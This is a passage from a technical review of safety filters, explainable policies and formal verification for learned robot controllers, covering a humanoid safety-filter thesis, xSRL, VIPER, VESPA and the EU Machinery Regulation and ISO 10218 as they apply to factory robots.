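This replaces the sum in the ordinary Bellman equation with a minimum, so a comfortable margin later can't make up for a collision now. Suppose the robot has two ways to deal with an obstacle:

| Action | Margin now | Next step | Two steps on | Three steps on | Sum | Smallest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.9 | 0.3 |
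| Swerve | 0.8 | −0.1 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 3.9 | −0.1 |

A robot that added up its margins would swerve. A robot that looks at the smallest one brakes.

The full theory also covers disturbances, meaning anything the robot doesn't control, by assuming the worst one at every moment. A worker could count as a disturbance with a top speed of two metres per second. If the value is still positive, the robot can avoid the worker whatever the worker does within that limit. This comes closest to the guarantee the factory wants, because it has a stated property, a stated assumption about people, and a rule that takes control when the value gets close to zero. But it needs an accurate model of how the robot moves, and the exact calculation takes much more computation as the number of variables grows, which makes it impractical for a humanoid with 29 joints.

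Li (2026), in *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion*, a master's thesis from Washington University in St. Louis, gets around this by learning the value and by filtering only three numbers: the forward speed, sideways speed and turning rate sent to a Unitree G1 humanoid. A separate controller moves the joints. The critic receives features from a camera, a LiDAR or both, along with the robot's own joint readings, and learns from the target

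$$y = (1-\gamma)\,h + \gamma \min\left\{h,\ Q(z',a')\right\}$$

where $z'$ is the next set of features and $a'$ is an action from a safety policy trained alongside the critic with SAC. Whenever the critic rates the navigation command below a threshold, the safety policy takes over.

Li first tested the filters in a simulated laboratory with up to two bins near the robot's path. On the real robot, there were ten arrangements of start, goal and bin, with the bin always in the way. Between two rounds of real tests, Li fine-tuned the filters on 157 walks recorded under remote control. These are the shares of runs with a collision:

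| Sensors used by the filter | Simulation | Real robot, before fine-tuning | Real robot, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 49% | 100% | 100% |
| Camera | 30% | 80% | 50% |
| LiDAR | 20% | 30% | 10% |
| Both | 18% | 20% | 10% |

With both sensors and fine-tuning, the robot reached its goal without a collision in 80% of runs. This is useful progress on a real humanoid, but it doesn't guarantee safety. If the 10% collision rate means one collision in ten runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The bin also stood still, so these runs didn't test whether the robot could avoid a moving worker.

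The filter didn't enforce its stated property either. The margin treats anything within one metre of an obstacle as failure, yet with both sensors and fine-tuning, the robot's closest approach to the bin averaged 0.68 metres, measured between their centres. In simulation, the average was 0.84 metres. The layout may be part of the reason the robot came within a metre. In one run that Li describes, the goal was two metres ahead with the bin in between, so the robot could hardly have reached the goal while staying a metre from the bin. In the exact theory, such a conflict would be detectable, because a state with no safe way forward has a value of zero or less. With the learned filter, the robot sometimes got past the bin and sometimes hit it.

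The theorems in the thesis assume exact values and a known state. The robot used a neural network's estimate of the values, based on camera and LiDAR features, and an imperfect fallback safety policy. The proofs don't apply to the robot unless someone bounds the error of each part.

The filter is more useful for explanation than an ordinary critic because it takes part in every decision while the robot walks. "The safety filter stopped that command because it rated the command unsafe" would faithfully explain why the robot left its planned path. It wouldn't explain why the robot then went left, because the safety policy is another neural network.

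### Using explanations to find and repair faults

These four methods start with the constraint, and any explanation is a by-product. *xSRL* (Shefin, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) instead starts with a finished policy, explains it, uses the explanation to look for dangerous behaviour, and then corrects any it finds.

One method trains two critics for a fixed policy, one to predict future reward and one to predict the future cost of breaking safety rules. It also summarises the policy as a graph. Each node is a group of similar situations with a description in English, and each arrow is an action the agent tends to take in those situations. The critics' estimates give each node an expected reward and a risk. A developer can use the graph to find the riskiest situations and attack the agent in them by forcing it to take harmful actions.

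A shield fixes this problem by having a separate safety policy choose another action when the risk critic rates the risk of the original action above a threshold. The switching rule is nearly the same as the one in the humanoid's filter, and it lets the critic limit the agent's actions rather than only describe the agent. The updated graph labels each arrow as a task or safety decision, depending on which policy usually made it.

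Shefin and colleagues tested this on two simulated navigation tasks. When they attacked a SAC agent at half the opportunities in risky situations, its safety fell by about 72%. With the best safety policy they tried, the same attacks had little effect. They didn't have to retrain the original policy, which would be convenient for a factory with a robot already in service.

The graph described the agents only roughly. It correctly predicted 63% of the unshielded agent's actions, but at most 34% of the actions of each of the three safer agents. Its risk values were off by 33% to 63%, depending on the agent. Some of this error is unavoidable, because each node averages over many situations.

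In a study with 270 people, those who saw the full explanation answered 77% of questions about the safer agents correctly, compared with 74% for those who saw the graph without risk values and 69% for those who saw only the risk values. For agents under attack with no protection, people scored 60% with either the full explanation or the graph alone. Overall, people who saw the full explanation were also no better at picking the safer of two agents than those who saw the graph alone.

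All of this evidence comes from tests. Shefin and colleagues prove nothing about the shielded agent, and they choose the shield's threshold by trying different values in each environment. Unlike the theorems, their method searches for failures in the system as built, including its learned parts. But it searches where the risk critic predicts high risk. If the critic underestimates the risk in some situation, the developer has no reason to attack the robot there, and the shield won't activate.

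## Verifying a simpler policy in place of the network

Attacking a robot in the situations that look riskiest, as Shefin and colleagues do, can reveal failures but can't rule them out. A proof has to cover every situation its assumptions allow, which is hard for a network with thousands of weights. Some researchers therefore replace the network with a policy simple enough to check completely, usually a **decision tree**. Using such a tree, the factory robot might first check whether anything is within one metre. If so, it stops. If not, it checks whether anything is within three metres. If so, it drives slowly, and otherwise it drives at full speed. This tree has five nodes: two checks and three actions.

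### Copying the network into a tree

Finding a good tree directly is difficult. As *SPOT* (2025) explains, the number of possible trees grows so quickly with depth that trying them all is practical only for very small ones. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, start from a trained network and copy it. Their algorithm, VIPER, repeats four steps:

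1. Run the network and record the states it visits. From the second round on, run the latest tree instead.
2. Label each state with the action the network would take there.
3. Resample the states so that those where a wrong action would cost the most appear most often.
4. Fit a new tree to the result.

VIPER runs both the network and the tree because a tree's mistakes lead to states the network would never reach, and the next tree must be trained on examples from those states. After the last round, VIPER keeps the best tree from any round.

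The weight of a state in the third step is the gap between the value of the network's action and the value of the worst action:

$$\ell(s) = V^*(s) - \min_a Q^*(s,a)$$

On an open floor, the network's action might be worth 18 and the worst action 17.5, which gives a weight of 0.5. With a worker just ahead, the values might be 10 and −20, for a weight of 30. The second state is then 60 times as likely to appear in the training data, so the tree uses most of its limited number of questions on situations like it.

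Bastani and colleagues show why simple agreement with the original policy is a poor target for a copy. In one example, a corridor has a side exit near its left end that leads to a prize, and a slightly smaller prize at its right end. The best policy walks left and takes the side exit. A copy that always walks left matches this policy everywhere except at the exit, but it misses the exit and earns nothing. A copy that always walks right disagrees with the best policy almost everywhere, yet earns nearly as much.

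The weighting also keeps trees small. On Atari Pong, VIPER matched the network's perfect score with 769 nodes, while the same kind of copying without the weights needed 7,967. Bastani and colleagues prove a limit on how much reward a weighted copy can lose, but the proof doesn't extend to decision trees because training them doesn't have the mathematical form the proof requires.

PPO doesn't learn the Q-values used to compute the weights, so for networks trained with it, Bastani and colleagues use the logarithm of each action's probability instead. A state then gets a large weight when the network gives one action a much higher probability than another, which may not be where a mistake would do the most harm. Bastani and colleagues did not try weighting states by the collision component alone, but an engineer with a decomposed Q-function could do this to make the copy most accurate around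 people.

### What the proofs cover

They proved four properties, all in simulation:

| Task | Tree | Property | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari Pong | 769 nodes | Small changes in the readings don't change the action | Five randomly chosen states |
| Toy Pong | 31 nodes, then repaired | The paddle never misses the ball | No friction, and a minimum vertical speed for the ball |
| Cart-pole, moving right | 3 nodes | The pole stays up | First ten steps, simplified physics |
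| Cart-pole, standing still | 3 nodes, with a formula at each end point | The pole settles upright | Starts very close to balance, approximate physics |

The toy Pong result is the most complete. The checker only had to show that a ball coming down from the upper half of the screen always goes back up within 40 steps. Since the same argument then applies to the next descent, the paddle never misses. The tree had played perfectly in tests, but on the first attempt the checker found that the paddle could swing back and forth and miss a ball near the edge of the screen. Bastani and colleagues examined this case by hand, found where the tree chose a clearly bad action, and added a question at the top of the tree to prevent it. The repaired tree passed in under five seconds.

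The other three results establish less. The Pong property needs no model of the game, but a tree that consistently chose the wrong action would also satisfy it. One cart-pole result covers only ten steps, or a fifth of a second. The other is that the pole settles upright, but neither the network nor the tree copied from it had this property, so Bastani and colleagues had to copy a conventional controller instead.

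### A proof about the tree covers only the tree

The checker found a fault in the decision tree copied from the toy Pong network, but the network did not have it. Bastani and colleagues add that they have no way of knowing whether the network has other faults. Repairing the tree therefore proved nothing about the network.

Suppose an engineer copies the factory robot's network into a tree, proves that the tree always stops for anyone within a metre, and finds that the tree and the network agree on 99% of decisions. If the tree controls the robot, the proof applies, and safety doesn't depend on how closely the tree matches the network. Even a poor copy can be provably safe, though it may deliver fewer parts. If the network still controls the robot, the proof doesn't cover the 1% of decisions where it differs from the tree. At 50 actions a second, a one-minute trip includes 3,000 decisions,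 so the two would differ on about 30 of them, and all 30 could occur when someone is close. The engineer also measured the 99% only on test trips, and agreement might be lower on a busier shift.

Running the network and the decision tree together, and following the tree whenever they differ, is the same as deploying the tree. The network can still make most decisions if a checked policy can overrule it, as in a safety filter, but then the proof has to cover the filter, and the filter has to stay on.

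### How far the proofs reach in 2026

König, Marton and colleagues (2026), in *VESPA*, show that a tree that passes a ten-step proof can still fail later. They used VIPER to make 21 new trees for cart-pole and checked each one over 200 steps. None passed, and for 20 of them they found actual starting positions from which the pole fell or the cart left its track. Most of these 20 trees did not perform especially well, but they included two of the three with nearly perfect scores. One of those two failed from only 12 of 100 million starting positions, so a test of 1,000 attempts would have about one chance in 8,000 of finding the fault. All three high-scoring trees passed the check for the first ten steps.

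König and colleagues check a tree by calculating its **reachable set**, which contains every state the robot could get into from a given range of starting states. Take the five-node tree above, and suppose the robot covers 0.5 metres per step at full speed and 0.2 metres when driving slowly. It starts somewhere between 2.9 and 3.1 metres from a person who is standing still. The three-metre question splits this range in two:

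| Starting distance | Action | Distance after one step |
|---|---|---|
| 2.9 to 3.0 m | Drive slowly | 2.7 to 2.8 m |
| 3.0 to 3.1 m | Full speed | 2.5 to 2.6 m |

From then on, the robot drives slowly in both cases until it is within a metre, and its last step starts at just over one metre. A few subtractions therefore show, for all the infinitely many starting points in the range, that the robot never comes closer than 0.8 metres.

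A real policy depends on several quantities at once, so each range becomes a box with one side per quantity, and the tree's tests repeatedly split the boxes into more pieces. The calculation rounds each box outwards so that it can't leave out a reachable state. This makes a "safe" result a proof, but it can also make the check report a safe policy as "unsafe". On cart-pole, the rounding was tiny at each step, but it added up. When König and colleagues split the starting ranges that led to the first failures into smaller boxes, the check got past the original failing step in 16 of 21 cases.

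Their main contribution is to use the failures for training. VESPA traces each failing box back to earlier states, retrains the tree with half of its practice attempts starting there, and checks it again. The comparison is with a version that retrains from ordinary starting positions:

| Measure | Before | VESPA | Ordinary starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole: average number of steps proved safe | 63.8 | at least 92.7 | at least 85.2 |
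| Cart-pole: average score out of 500 | 496 | 423 | 477 |
| Mountain car: runs ending in a full proof | none | 53 of 60 | 46 of 60 |

No cart-pole tree reached the full 200 steps. In 40 of the 48 VESPA runs, the checker ran out of memory first, although the task has only four state variables. Cart-pole runs at 50 steps a second, so 92.7 steps is less than two seconds. Trees with deeper proofs also scored worse, possibly because the practice attempts ended at step 200 while scoring continued to step 500.

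The mountain-car results look much better, and the scores rose slightly. But the task has only two state variables, and "safe" means that the car reaches the top of a hill within 200 steps, so the proof shows that the car completes its task, not that it avoids anything.

### Trees trained directly and trees that walk

König and colleagues used SYMPOL, a method that applies PPO to a decision tree, to train the trees that VESPA retrained. Because these trees were trained from the start rather than copied from a network, there was no network whose actions they could fail to match. *Towards Automated Semantic Interpretability in Reinforcement Learning via Vision-Language Models* (2025) lists several other ways to train trees directly, including one for continuous actions such as velocities. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) still copies a network into a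 tree, then cuts branches to make the tree easier to read. If cutting a branch changes any action, a proof about the original tree no longer applies to the pruned one.

Walking needs far larger trees than balancing a pole. Bastani and colleagues copied a PPO network into a decision tree for half-cheetah, a simulated runner whose policy turns 17 readings into six joint commands. The tree scored 4,014 points, about 96% of the network's 4,189, but it needed 9,757 nodes, and they did not prove any properties of it. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025), which studies the trade-off between readability and performance, includes the same runner but uses trees capped at sizes from 4 to 128 nodes.

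The half-cheetah result shows that a tree can perform nearly as well as a network on a simulated running task, but not that the tree would work on a real legged robot or that anyone could follow its nearly ten thousand nodes. A program could still check a tree of that size one branch at a time, which is a reason to use trees even when people can't read them. But it would have to track boxes with at least 17 dimensions, and König and colleagues ran out of memory with four dimensions.

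### Checking the network itself

Engineers can also keep the network and prove something about its outputs without understanding how it works. The simplest method passes ranges through the network instead of single numbers. If one input lies between 1 and 2 and another between 0 and 3, twice the first minus the second must lie between −1 and 4. Repeating this for every unit in every layer gives limits on the robot's command for a whole region of inputs.

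These limits are always valid but often too wide. Suppose two units output the same reading, somewhere between 1 and 2, and the next unit subtracts one from the other. The true result is always 0, but the ranges allow anything from −1 to 1. In a deep network, this extra width builds up until the limits are useless. Exact methods avoid the problem by handling each combination of on and off units separately. With 30 units that could be either, there may be more than a billion combinations, so the size of the network becomes the main obstacle.

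Bastani and colleagues timed one such exact tool, Reluplex, on a Pong network. At five states, they measured how far the readings could change before the action changed. Their own method, applied to the tree, took under three seconds per state. Reluplex took between 12 seconds and 11 minutes at four of the states and had not finished the fifth after an hour. These figures are from 2018, and newer tools may be faster.

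A check like this covers a single decision. To prove that the robot stays safe over time, the engineer has to feed the range of possible commands into a model of the environment, work out the range of next states, and repeat. Any overestimate of the range of commands then adds to the overestimate from the model. According to König and colleagues, earlier proofs for the mountain car, one of them from a tool for neural networks, covered only 15% to 30% of the starting positions that VESPA's proofs cover. Another system they describe, Trainify, divides the states into a finite number of regions and trains the network on those regions. This makes the network easier to check, but it has to be retrained whenever the regions have to change.

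Verifying a tree instead of the network still requires a model of the environment, and VESPA needs one in which every action has a single known result. A proof could allow for a worker's movement by widening the box of positions the worker might occupy at each step. If people can walk at two metres per second, that box grows by four metres in every direction within two seconds and soon fills the aisle. The checker would then report a possible collision for almost any policy that keeps the robot moving. For the LiDAR-guided robot, the model would also have to predict how every range reading changes as the robot and the people move.

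Some useful properties can be proved without such a model. For example, an engineer could try to prove that the network commands a speed of zero whenever any LiDAR beam reads less than a metre. Engineers would still have to check whether the LiDAR detects everyone and whether the robot can brake in time, but they already know how to test sensors and brakes.

### What reading the policy adds to a proof

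A checker can verify a policy that nobody understands, and reading a policy is unlikely to reveal a fault as rare as the one that affected 12 starting positions in 100 million. These are good reasons not to accept an explanation in place of a proof.

A checker's result depends on the property and the environment model it is given, and either can be wrong. A robot that never leaves its charger satisfies "never drive within 0.8 metres of a person". So does the five-node tree, as long as people stand still. Readable value components could help an engineer notice what the property leaves out. If the collision value drops whenever the robot carries a long part, the engineer might realise that the load can come within 0.8 metres of a person even when the robot's base does not. The property also has to be read to understand VESPA's mountain-car proofs, where "safe" means reaching the hilltop.

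A readable policy can also be easier to repair. Bastani and colleagues could see which action their toy Pong tree got wrong and in what situation, so they fixed it by adding one question. That tree had only 31 nodes, though, and VESPA repairs its trees by retraining, without anyone reading them. For a large policy, people probably contribute more by choosing the property and questioning the model than by inspecting the policy line by line.

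### What the machinery rules ask for

From 20 January 2027, European Union law will require some robots to explain their actions. On that date, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, replaces the Machinery Directive. Where relevant, manufacturers must design a machine with "self-evolving behaviour" and varying levels of autonomy so that it tells operators, in a comprehensible way, "what it is going to do and why". This requirement appears under ergonomics, with rules against demanding postures and monitoring that needs long concentration, rather than under the rules on safe control systems.

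The Regulation's control rules concern what the machine does. Errors in its logic must not lead to hazardous situations, and an autonomous machine must stay within its defined task and movement space. Manufacturers must also keep a technical file with a risk assessment, the results of design calculations, tests and inspections, and the explanations needed to understand how the machine operates. For autonomous machines whose safety depends on sensor data, the file also describes the system's capabilities, limitations, development and testing, where appropriate. An account of the robot's reward components could be one of the explanations, but it wouldn't replace the test results. The Regulation doesn't require a formal proof, although a proof about a deployed tree would fit among the design calculations.

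A manufacturer needs an independent assessor, called a notified body, to certify a machine in which machine learning with self-evolving behaviour performs a safety function, such as detecting people and stopping. The draft minutes of the European Commission's expert group on machinery confirm this (MEG, 2026). It is unclear which robots the rule covers because, as the certification company Intertek (2025) notes, the EU Machinery Regulation never defines "self-evolving behaviour". The term might or might not include a network whose weights stay fixed after training. The Commission's official guide could settle this, but IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reports that the drafting group had still not agreed its text on AI safety functions in October 2026.

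More detailed rules for AI will come later. In 2026 the European Union removed machinery from the part of its AI Act that directly imposes requirements on high-risk systems. The Commission must instead write matching requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, object to the delay on behalf of European trade unions. They imagine a forklift whose AI brake fails to recognise a person, with no record to show the driver whether the sensors, the training data or the AI system was at fault. The Machinery Regulation requires software-based safety systems in self-evolving, autonomous machines to record data on their safety decisions and keep it for a year. But this rule makes the data available only to national authorities that make a reasoned request, so it would give the forklift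 driver no right to see it.

ISO 10218, the international standard for industrial robots, sets requirements for specific safety functions. According to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, the 2025 edition gives most functions a default performance level, a rating from a to e of how reliably they must work. A protective stop, which halts the robot when a sensor detects someone, defaults to level d, meaning less than one dangerous failure per million hours on average. Designers can depart from the default only after a more thorough risk assessment. Part 1 of the standard (ISO, 2025) has a chapter on verification and validation, but none of the headings in its main chapters refers to machine learning or explanations.

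Since 7 September 2026, manufacturers that follow the standard have been legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers, but only under the outgoing Directive. A manufacturer cannot substitute an explanation for a working safety function under either the standard's performance levels or the Regulation's list of evidence. For the factory robot, the easiest route may be to keep the learned policy out of the safety function. A separate scanner and brake, built and tested to performance level d, could stop the wheels whatever the policy commands. The robot's reward components could then help explain to the worker why it was heading toward them.
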